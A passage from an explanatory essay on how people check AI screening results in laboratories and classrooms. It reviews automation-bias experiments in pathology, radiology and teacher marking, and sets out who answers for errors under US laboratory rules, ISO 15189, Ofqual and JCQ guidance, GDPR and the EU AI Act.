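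Supporters of detectors often agree that a score proves nothing, but argue that it can still help a teacher decide whom to talk to. Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, told THE Journal that educators should use the score to start a conversation with the student, and the Australian National University's *AI writing detection now available in Turnitin* gave staff similar advice. An opinion piece in FutureFive Australia compares detectors with health screening, which people find useful even though it produces false alarms.

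There is a good case for this. At their strictest settings, GPTZero and Pangram make few mistakes on wholly human text, and the admissions officers were far less accurate without them. Where AI writing is common, most flags at these settings will be right. A teacher without a detector will still suspect some students, perhaps those with an unusual style or an accent, and no one can measure that teacher's false-positive rate. An early talk may also help a student who has misunderstood the rules, before anything serious happens.

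But the comparison with health screening fails at the second stage. A woman with an abnormal smear can have a biopsy, whereas the only further test for a flagged essay is often a conversation with the student, which may reveal little. The University of Melbourne Student Union (UMSU) describes a student whose hearing lasted about five minutes. The panel asked only whether the student could think of a reason why their writing might have come up as AI-generated. An honest student can't answer that, because they don't know what the software reacted to. Someone at the hearing acknowledged that the technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation the following week.

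It also matters who starts the conversation and when. A tutor who asks about an essay in the week after it was due can learn something about how the student worked. An integrity officer who writes at the end of the semester, while results are on hold, has already made an accusation, even if the officer calls it a concern. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* discusses press reports of students in this position who had to prove their innocence.

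If a tutor also asked unflagged students, either all of them or a random selection, to explain a paragraph of their essays, an invitation to meet would no longer imply guilt. The tutor would also learn how well honest students usually do, and might find AI essays that the detector had missed. These meetings take time, though, and the department may not have enough of it for a large class.

Some universities have changed their assignments instead. The University of New England in Australia turned off Turnitin's AI indicator on 18 February 2026. UNE explained that students may now use AI freely in "learning tasks", while "assurance tasks" take place in controlled conditions where staff don't need the indicator. The University of Sydney has a similar two-part system. Watching a student write gives a supervisor independent evidence that a detector cannot provide, but a few supervised hours are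 a poor substitute for a long research essay. If supervision is by webcam and software flags suspicious moments, somebody still has to watch the recordings.

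## Experiments on people who check a machine's answers

Opening a flagged recording helps only if the viewer notices when the software is wrong. To measure how often people notice, researchers have shown them answers that came, or supposedly came, from an AI, and made sure that some were wrong. Seeing these answers often improved people's average accuracy, but it also led some people to abandon correct answers of their own.

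Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a number that an AI had supposedly found in it, and had to decide whether the number was right. The researchers had prepared these suggestions themselves, imitating real mistakes by language models, such as taking a figure from the wrong year.

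The researchers randomly split the workers in half in three separate ways. Half had to type in the correct number whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Half saw three correct suggestions first, and half saw three wrong ones. Half could also win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

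Having to type the number reduced corrections. Workers let more wrong suggestions through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68% for those who had to type and 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics.

In a real workflow, the effect would depend on how often the AI is wrong. If nearly all its answers are right, a checker has many chances to reject a correct answer and few to miss a wrong one. The extra typing needed to reject an answer might then raise overall accuracy while letting more of the AI's mistakes into the record. A laboratory that worries mainly about those mistakes should make it as easy to reject an answer as to accept it.

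The bonus made no meaningful difference, and neither did the first three suggestions. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who liked AI and automation missed more errors and were less accurate than the sceptics. But more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured workers inclined to reject them. If the AI had been more accurate, the sceptics' unnecessary rejections might have cancelled out their advantage.

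How often workers caught a mistake also depended heavily on the kind of mistake. They caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the reporting rules to detect.

### Better averages and new mistakes

Unlike crowdworkers, laboratory specialists have years of training and know that a patient may depend on the result. Specialists can still benefit from AI. In a 2023 experiment on blood cells, junior staff classified 60.3% of abnormal cells correctly without AI and 75.5% with it. But that average does not show whether AI also caused mistakes. Among 100 abnormal cells, a rise from 60 to 75 correct answers could mean that AI fixed 15 mistakes and caused none, or that it fixed 25 and caused 10.

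Separating the two requires each person's answers to the same items with and without AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) collected such answers from 28 people, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. The AI was a real model, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

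With AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. But some DNA tests require a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, because too few can produce a false negative. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the participant switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one.

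The 38 harmful changes were 7% of all 560 estimates. This percentage understates how often people gave in when the AI was wrong, because the total also includes cases in which the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. However, nobody repeated the task without AI, so some participants might have changed their minds anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate:

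Reliance = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI|)

Here "own" is the person's estimate without AI. If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, reliance is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance was 0.51. Averaging two opinions can be sensible when they are independent and equally good. But if the sample really contains 20% tumour cells, averaging moves the pathologist's estimate to the wrong side of the 25% line. Participants relied less on the AI when its estimates were poor, but they still moved towards those estimates.

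In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists read 115 slides of larynx tissue with and without AI. The order was random, with at least two weeks between readings. The AI chose one of four diagnoses, from normal tissue to invasive carcinoma, and showed a confidence score and a map of the areas that had influenced its choice.

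With AI, the pathologists' sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, or from about 54 misses to 35 in 312 readings of carcinoma slides. In 19 of the 35, the AI had missed the carcinoma too. These 19 misses came from only six slides, which had problems such as crushed tissue or a cut at an awkward angle. In five of the 19 readings, the pathologist had recognised the carcinoma without AI. Five is a small number, and people sometimes change their diagnosis on a second reading, but a missed carcinoma can delay treatment.

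Less experienced pathologists tended to follow the AI further. Two of them accepted its diagnosis of normal tissue or mild changes on carcinoma slides, while a specialist who was also misled still called the lesion high-grade. Experience also made a difference in two radiology experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The suggestions presented as the AI's were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, and saw some false alarms from AI.

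| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | False-alarm scans rated unremarkable, without AI | The same scans, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the harm, because a correct suggestion may have helped readers reach the figure of about 80% in the second column. The aneurysm figures compare the same scans with and without AI, but each experience group has only 30 ratings. Both experiments suggest that a laboratory should not assign the check to its most junior employee simply because the AI has already done the difficult part.

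Checkers can also read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents in breast imaging received false AI estimates of a patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Scoring only the category would have missed these errors.

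An average can look excellent even when wrong answers do real harm. The readers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, judged each image before they saw any AI feedback. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the fall was 9.6 points. If the AI is wrong in a share w of cases and these effects stay the same:

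Average change in accuracy = (1 − w) × 13.4 − w × 4.8

With an AI that is wrong in one case in ten, average accuracy would rise by 11.6 points. It would still rise unless the AI was wrong in about three cases out of four. A laboratory that measures only average accuracy could therefore approve an AI that makes its staff less accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong.

Many tests of AI do not include a person who checks its answers. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies, compared the AI with pathologists working alone but did not test pathologists working with it. The study calls automation bias in pathology an important risk that has not been fully characterised.

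### Teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the student's five answers were right. For some teachers the student had four right and deserved 8, and for others the student had one right and deserved 2. The suggested mark was presented as coming from either a colleague or an AI. The teachers then gave their own mark.

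When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.38 points if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too generous, the averages were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

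The AI label therefore had a modest effect. The larger problem is that teachers left much of a three-point error uncorrected regardless of who had supposedly made it, even with a list that gave them the answer. Some teachers may not have marked strictly by the list, and every group saw a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion. It also cannot show whether teachers would have accepted a correct suggestion, because every suggestion was wrong.

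Goulas and colleagues' explanation, that teachers thought a strict AI was competent, is less convincing. The researchers report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations, but interpret their statistical analysis as showing that the AI label raised perceived ability when the mark was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so they may have been justifying it.

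### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

Errors were much more common in these experiments than they would be with a good screen. They made up 12 of the 40 mammogram suggestions, four of the seven scored tables and all of the teachers' marks. This matters because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 psychology experiment, volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

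Training does not remove the effect. Another team showed photographs of cervical cells to cytologists in Boston. The cytologists missed 17% of the abnormal photographs when half the photographs were abnormal, and 30% when only 2% or 5% were. A group in South Wales also showed the effect. The effect may partly explain why readers in the Manchester trial passed abnormal cells that the machine had shown them.

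A screen can help with this problem because positives are more common among the items a person sees. In the earlier hypothetical batch of 10,000 items, only 2% were positive, but 16% of the flagged items were. If rarity affects the checker as it did the cytologists, looking only at flagged items should make the checker more likely to recognise a positive.

The screen's errors may also become rare. A person who checks every machine draft may encounter one error in ten drafts at first and one in 200 after an update. The cytology result suggests that this person would then miss a larger share of the errors, although searching for abnormal cells and judging an AI's answer are different tasks. The total number of missed errors could still fall. If the miss rate rose from 17% to 30%, the checker would miss 17 errors in 1,000 drafts before the update and one or two after it.

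### When people reject a correct answer

Checkers can also distrust the machine too much. One of the suggestions in *Bias in the Loop* was correct, but workers could see this only if they knew the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% accepted it.

The pathologists who read the larynx slides also rejected correct diagnoses from the AI. In 15 readings, the AI correctly identified a carcinoma, but the pathologist called it high-grade dysplasia, the stage before cancer. The AI's confidence was high in 12 of these. By comparison, the pathologists seem to have missed a carcinoma by giving up their own correct diagnosis in five readings. Calling a carcinoma high-grade dysplasia still misses the cancer, though it is less harmful than calling it normal.

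But the same pathologists correctly overruled the AI on three cases of high-grade dysplasia that it had called carcinoma, two of them with high confidence. Telling them to trust confident answers would have prevented some errors but caused others. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that participants were reluctant to accept an estimate that contradicted their own, whether the AI was right or wrong.

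Beck and colleagues review earlier research which found that people come to distrust an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is better than people overall. The workers in their own experiment did not react this way to three early errors, perhaps because they did not recognise all the errors or because they judged each table afresh.

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot in schools around Puget Sound in Washington State. Teachers liked the AI's written feedback but questioned its scores, and they treated neither as final. The pilot collected opinions from volunteers, so it cannot show how often teachers rejected a correct score.

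A remedy for automation bias should therefore help people catch more of the machine's mistakes without making them reject many more of its correct answers. The second condition is necessary because a checker who rejected every answer would catch every mistake.

### Remedies with some experimental evidence

The most obvious remedy is to have people judge an item before they see the AI's answer. The radiography study used this order, and its participants still lost accuracy when the AI was wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so judging first may still have reduced the harm.

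When checkers judge an answer before seeing the machine's, and the software keeps that first judgment, a supervisor can also see when a checker changed an answer, or send every disagreement to a third person. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, had annotators mark answers before they saw any automated score, which gave the team independent marks for comparison. But this order saves little time, because the checker still does the whole task.

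A much easier measure is to warn people about AI's errors and biases. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that such warnings reduced how much people adopted those biases. General instructions may not be enough for a difficult slide, though. The pathologists in the larynx study received a written guide and a video tutorial, but the less experienced ones still disregarded low confidence scores.

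Participants in two studies could see evidence to help them check the AI's answers, but they still followed some wrong ones. The larynx study showed pathologists the areas that had influenced the AI, and Rosbach and colleagues showed theirs the cells it had detected. Neither study compared the AI's answer with and without this evidence, so the evidence may still have prevented some mistakes. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues also cite a mammography study that suggests more explanation does not solve the problem. For teachers, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a trial registered for autumn 2025, was designed to compare marking with no AI, with an AI mark alone, and with an AI mark and a short reason.

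Some evidence also suggests that hurry makes things worse. With a ten-second limit, reliance in the tumour-cell experiment rose from 0.48 to 0.54. There were 19 harmful changes both with and without the limit, but the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points with it. This supports giving people enough time for each item. It does not show where to set a daily limit, such as the 100 slides allowed in American cytology, because a countdown on one image is very different from the last hour of a long shift.

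### Proposals for the checking stage

None of the experiments above directly tested the following measures in a laboratory or classroom check.

In staged unblinding, a person sees the AI's information one step at a time and records a judgment at each step. A cytologist might first view the unmarked slide, then the cells the AI selected, and finally its diagnosis. If the judgment changes, the record shows whether the cells or the diagnosis changed it. Seeing a cell they had missed is a better reason for someone to change their judgment than seeing an unexplained diagnosis.

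Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a distantly related idea in AI-assisted social science. People had to approve the research question and method before any results were visible, and fixed code replaced code written by the AI. Serious failures fell from 72% of research runs to 16%. A smaller experiment suggested that the human approvals and the fixed code each helped, but the researchers did not measure what people noticed when they checked.

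The larynx study's results suggest that a simpler measure would be to hide the AI's diagnosis whenever its confidence is low. All six carcinoma slides that both the AI and a pathologist misdiagnosed had low confidence scores. AI also barely improved pathologists' agreement with the reference diagnosis on low-confidence slides, where the kappa was 0.53 with AI and 0.52 without it. Hiding those diagnoses might therefore prevent some AI-induced errors with little loss of agreement. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues instead suggest a pop-up alert, which would keep the diagnosis visible but make the AI's low confidence harder to overlook.

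A laboratory could also make positives or AI errors less rare by planting known examples among the items. If 1,000 items include 20 positives, adding 89 known positives raises the share from 2% to 10% and the workload by about 9%. The planted items would have to look like ordinary ones, and the software would have to keep them out of patients' files. The cytology experiment compared very low rates with 50%, so it does not show that 10% would be enough. Planting a few errors only at the start of a shift might help even less, since three wrong suggestions at the start did not make the crowdworkers better at catching later ones.

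## Who answers for the result

Even a careful checker misses some of the machine's errors, so a laboratory or school must decide in advance who answers for them. In an American laboratory, the director remains responsible for results that software releases without human review. In an English school, a teacher who uses AI to help mark coursework must read all of the work and is responsible for the mark. Answering for a result can mean explaining it, correcting it or paying for the harm, and these duties may fall on different people.

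### Two mistakes and four roles

Suppose a patient has malaria, but the screen gives her slide a low score, so nobody looks at the images and the laboratory reports no parasites. Or suppose a chatbot overlooks a square root sign in a student's science coursework and proposes a low mark. The teacher accepts the mark, and the student fails.

| Role | What they control | Missed malaria | Failed student |
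|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the screen works and what warnings come with it | Maker of the model | Maker of the chatbot |
| Institution | Whether to use the screen, the threshold, staff time | Laboratory | School |
| Checker | The decision on each item they see | Microscopist, who never saw the slide | Teacher |
| Signatory | The release of the final result | Laboratory director, or someone the director authorises | Exam board, which issues the grade |

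If the AI wrongly screens out a slide, the microscopist is not at fault, because they never saw it. The fault is mostly the developer's if it had never tested the model on slides with that stain and had not warned buyers, and mostly the laboratory's if it had raised the score threshold for human review to save reading time.

Setting a threshold means deciding how much extra checking is acceptable to find one more positive, even if nobody writes that decision down. In the earlier hypothetical batch of 10,000 items, the lower threshold flagged eight more positives, and the checker had to read 246 extra items for each one. A laboratory may have good reasons to keep the higher threshold, but it should then answer for the eight missed cases, since neither the developer nor the checker made that choice.

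The same people can also hold several roles. The hospital laboratory in Çanakkale set its own limits for releasing blood results, so it partly developed the screen it used.

In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) considers software that classifies bone marrow cells to help diagnose a blood cancer. He says it is legally and philosophically unresolved whether the clinician, the developer or the institution is responsible when such a diagnosis harms a patient. How to divide the blame is indeed unresolved, but several laws already settle who must make sure the workflow is sound.

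### The slide nobody read

In the United States, 42 CFR 493.1445, *Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities*, lists the duties of the director of a laboratory that does highly complex tests. The director may delegate duties to qualified staff but must make sure the staff perform them properly, and remains responsible for this. The director must also ensure that the laboratory has checked the accuracy of its methods, employs enough competent people and reports results only when the test system is working properly.

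The regulation requires the director to specify in writing what each person may do, and whether a supervisor or the director must review results before the laboratory reports them. It does not mention automated screens, so applying it to the malaria slide takes some interpretation. But a laboratory that lets software release negative slides has decided that nobody needs to review them, and the director must put such decisions in writing. The director therefore answers for the unread slide, though the software's developer may share the fault.

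The laboratory director is responsible for the workflow but does not have to be present when a slide is examined. A director may run up to five laboratories and need visit each only once every six months, as long as staff can otherwise reach the director by phone or electronically. When a laboratory discovers that a result was wrong, other federal rules require it to promptly tell whoever ordered the test and issue a corrected report.

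Under ISO 15189:2022, the international standard for medical laboratories, the director may delegate duties but keeps ultimate responsibility for the laboratory. A laboratory that releases results automatically must validate and approve its release criteria before use, and the staff responsible for authorising results must understand the criteria. Staff must be able to identify the results that the software held for review and, where appropriate, find out who reviewed them. The laboratory must also be able to suspend automatic release quickly. Laboratories follow the standard to gain accreditation, which only some countries require.

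The developer has separate duties under device law. An American manufacturer generally has to show the FDA how well a new diagnostic device performs before selling it, and must provide adequate instructions. If it learns that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, it must normally report this within 30 days. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again.

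If the label gives a sensitivity of 95%, a single missed case is weak evidence of a malfunction. Ten misses from one batch of stain would be stronger evidence that something had gone wrong. The manufacturer can usually discover such a pattern only if laboratories notice and report the misses, which is difficult when nobody reads the slides the AI cleared.

In the European Union, manufacturers of diagnostic tests must report serious incidents within 15 days, including harm that results when a doctor relies on a wrong result. A new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, a patient who can show that a defect in the screening software injured her will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not help a failed student who loses a university place, because it covers only injury and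 damage to property or data.

If the screen had flagged the slide and the microscopist had mistaken the parasites for stain, the microscopist would answer for that judgment. But the director would still answer for how many slides the microscopist had to read that day. American cytology makes this division unusually clear by having a supervisor set a daily slide limit for each reader.

### The mark the teacher accepted

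Ofqual, England's exam regulator, told awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules because they require human judgment (Ofqual, 2024). It also cited possible bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, quotes the definition behind the rule, under which an assessor is "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

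The position has not changed since. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (January 2026), written by two of its staff, describes AI as promising for training markers and checking their work but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual updated its policy paper in July 2026. *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reports Ofqual's statement that its regulatory approach "remains the same".

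For regulated qualifications in England, this seems to exclude the Texas workflow and the acceptance rule from the Swiss chemistry exam, because AI alone decides many of the marks in each. It does not exclude all automatic marking, because Ofqual distinguishes AI from computer-based marking in which human experts set the scoring rules and the system cannot adapt beyond them. A program that checks multiple-choice answers against a key would count as computer-based marking of this kind.

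The e-Assessment Association, a trade body, wants more AI in assessment. Its response to the July update, *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, with low-confidence answers going to people. The association also points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard. But up to 9% of the AI's marks differed from the benchmark, and the agreement figure alone doesn't show how many of those answers went to a person.

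Coursework has its own rules because teachers often mark it themselves. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), guidance from the council that represents the main exam boards, lets schools decide whether teachers may use AI to help mark. If a school allows this, a human assessor must review all of the work, decide what mark it deserves regardless of the AI's output, and take responsibility for that mark. The head of the school or college is responsible for having arrangements for staff to mark coursework according to the exam board's instructions.

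Under these rules, the teacher in the example is responsible for the low mark. If he accepted the chatbot's comment about the formula without looking at the formula itself, he also broke the rule to review all the work. But that rule doesn't require him to decide on a mark before seeing the AI's. The Greek teachers who corrected only part of a three-point error had also looked at the student's results, and by this standard they would have been responsible for the rest of it.

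The guidance became controversial in November 2026. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots for Marking* reports that Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, called the policy preposterous. He objected that teachers had no training in AI marking and could use any chatbot they liked, including ones not designed for assessment. Education Secretary Lucy Powell had told Parliament she didn't believe AI had a place in marking students' work.

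Although the dispute was about "new" guidance, JCQ had already allowed AI-assisted marking in April 2025. A spokesperson defended JCQ by saying that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking, but the 2025 text bars it only as the sole marker. A teacher who reads everything but nearly always adopts the chatbot's mark might pass the 2025 test and fail the spokesperson's stricter one.

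A student who thinks a mark is wrong needs someone who can explain it. In January 2026, Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* reported that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, had warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker. A teacher who worked out the mark can point to the line where the student lost points. If he only accepted the chatbot's mark, he can either repeat the chatbot's reason, which in this case is false, or mark the work again.

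The exam board also answers for the grade it issues. In August 2026, Ofqual fined an awarding organisation, Excellence, Achievement & Learning, £150,000 after it assessed 44 apprentices against the wrong version of an assessment plan and failed to correct wrong results under its own procedures. Eight learners lost certificates they had received. In June, Ofqual had fined Cambridge English £875,000 over marking errors that affected more than 60,000 candidates. The apprenticeship case did not involve AI, but an exam board could hardly expect more lenient treatment because a machine made the mistake.

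### Who has to prove that a student cheated

When a detector flags an essay, the dispute is usually about evidence. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales. Its guidance on disciplinary procedures requires the university to prove the allegation, normally on the balance of probabilities. The OIA can recommend that a university reconsider a case, as it did for the autistic student.

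A university can use a detector score as part of its evidence, but it has to weigh the score against drafts, notes and the student's account. It cannot answer a complaint just by citing a high score. At Australian Catholic University, however, integrity officers asked accused students to supply their notes and search histories.

JCQ also tells schoolteachers in England to submit only coursework that they are confident is the student's own. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), which Bauckham sent in November, acknowledges that it is increasingly difficult to establish reliably who wrote extended, unsupervised work. Ofqual plans to propose changes to coursework in A-level history and English, which would help teachers more than another reminder to be vigilant.

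### When a score is already a decision

European data protection law gives patients and students some protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data.

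An institution might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold lenders scores predicting how likely people were to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

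The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but would have no duty to explain because it officially hadn't made a decision.

Universities that buy a detector are in a similar position. If a misconduct panel sees an 84% score and little else, the score arguably decides the case, and the panel can't explain how the software reached it. If the panel also examines drafts and interviews the student, the score has less influence. The judgment concerned credit, so a court would have to decide how far it extends to essays. It is even less clear how Article 22 applies to the malaria slide. A laboratory result is information for a doctor, but a doctor who reads "no parasites" may well send the patient home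 because of it.

The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 with its own test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The relevant provisions came into force in February 2026 and allow more automated decisions than before, except those that use health data or other sensitive information. The organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

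The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude a person who merely approves what the software proposes, but the Act doesn't specify how long or how closely someone has to look. A teacher who reads the coursework and could change the mark is probably involved enough, while one who glances at the total and clicks "next" probably isn't. Ofqual's rule is stricter than the data law because it bars AI from being the sole marker, even if students could ask for a human review afterwards.

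### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU AI Act of 2024 addresses some of this in more detail, but its main duties for these workflows do not apply yet. It lists several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including evaluating learning outcomes, which would cover essay scoring, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests, which would cover remote proctoring. A detector that checks homework is harder to classify, because the student did not write the homework during a test.

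The Act makes exceptions for AI that does little to influence a decision. Its preamble gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. This resembles the quality checks that Ofqual considers promising.

Article 14 mainly places a duty on developers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits, and disregard or reverse their output. Under the article, overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Most systems don't require a person to look at every item. But for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

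Under Article 26, the institution must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. If a high-risk education system helps make decisions about students, the institution must tell them.

A school that uses an ordinary chatbot for marking may bear even more responsibility. Under Article 25, someone who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties. On that reading, an EU school that told its teachers to mark final coursework with a general chatbot might have to show that the chatbot was fit for marking, which few schools are equipped to do.

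The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to two new dates. Medical AI can be high-risk because of the device law that covers it, in which case the later date applies.

| Rule | Who it mainly binds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 CFR 493.1445 | US laboratory directors | In force |
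| Ofqual's bar on AI as sole marker | Awarding organisations in England | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations making automated decisions in the EU | In force |
| "Meaningful human involvement" test | Organisations making automated decisions in the UK | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk education uses | Developers and institutions | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as many diagnostic devices | Developers and institutions | From 2 August 2028 |

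Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers students' emotions in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons. Proctoring software that claims to detect nervousness from a student's face would probably violate the ban.

### Blame without control

Several of these rules depend on a person catching the machine's mistakes, but the experiments on checking suggest that people often miss them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator may take the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what happened. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air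 France Flight 447.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He argued that such policies can make matters worse, because a nominal check makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

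The coursework teacher fits Elish's description fairly well. He may not have chosen the chatbot, cannot inspect it and has a lot of other work to mark, yet JCQ makes him responsible for the result. The objection applies much less to the American laboratory director. She can change the threshold, hire another microscopist or switch the screen off, so if the law makes her answer for an unread slide, it holds her responsible for something she can control.

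Oversight may also become harder over time. Gitau points out that pathologists who leave routine cells to AI may lose some of the skill they need to recognise its mistakes. A hospital could then still have a qualified person sign every report, but the signature would gradually become less useful as a check. He raises this as a risk and does not measure it.

A good reply to Elish and Green is that if nobody in particular answers for a result, the patient or student may have nobody to ask. A named signatory can reopen the file, look at the slide or the equation and issue a correction without first establishing whether the model, the threshold or the checker was at fault. In Massachusetts, the third-grade teacher needed someone who could get the essays rescored, and the contractor had them rescored within weeks. An explanation of how the scoring engine had failed would have been much less urgent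 for her students.

This reply is about correcting errors, but the objection is mainly about punishment. A laboratory can require the signatory to correct every wrong result and still investigate the developer and its own threshold before disciplining anyone. A signatory who can't see the original images or get a new test can do little to correct an error for the patient.

### What a checker needs

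It is fair to hold a checker responsible for an error if they had a reasonable chance of catching it, which requires enough time to judge each item. If the institution allows ten seconds for an essay that takes three minutes to read, it has in effect decided to accept the machine's mark and should answer for that mark itself. Article 26 mentions "support" but not time, so an institution would be wise to write down how long it expects each check to take.

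The checker also needs evidence beyond the machine's answer. The microscopist needs the images, and the teacher needs the original page with its square root sign. For an essay that software has flagged as AI-written, such evidence may not exist, and a confident finding of cheating would then be unfair however careful the checker was. The checker should be free to record that they can't tell, and the university would then have to drop the case or find other evidence.

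A competent checker needs skill at the task and some knowledge of where the screening software goes wrong. A pathologist can be excellent at reading slides and still not know that the software performs poorly on crushed tissue. The developer is usually best placed to supply that information, and the institution has to make sure it reaches the checkers.

Finally, the checker needs authority to override the screen, in practice as well as in policy. Gitau recommends software that makes it easy to disagree with the AI, and Beck and colleagues found that people corrected fewer errors when rejecting an answer meant extra typing. Managers can also discourage overrides, for example by asking staff to justify their decisions only when they disagree with the AI. A checker who keeps finding the same fault should be able to get the screen suspended, because overriding individual results doesn't correct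 the items the screen has already cleared.

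## How to test a workflow and keep testing it

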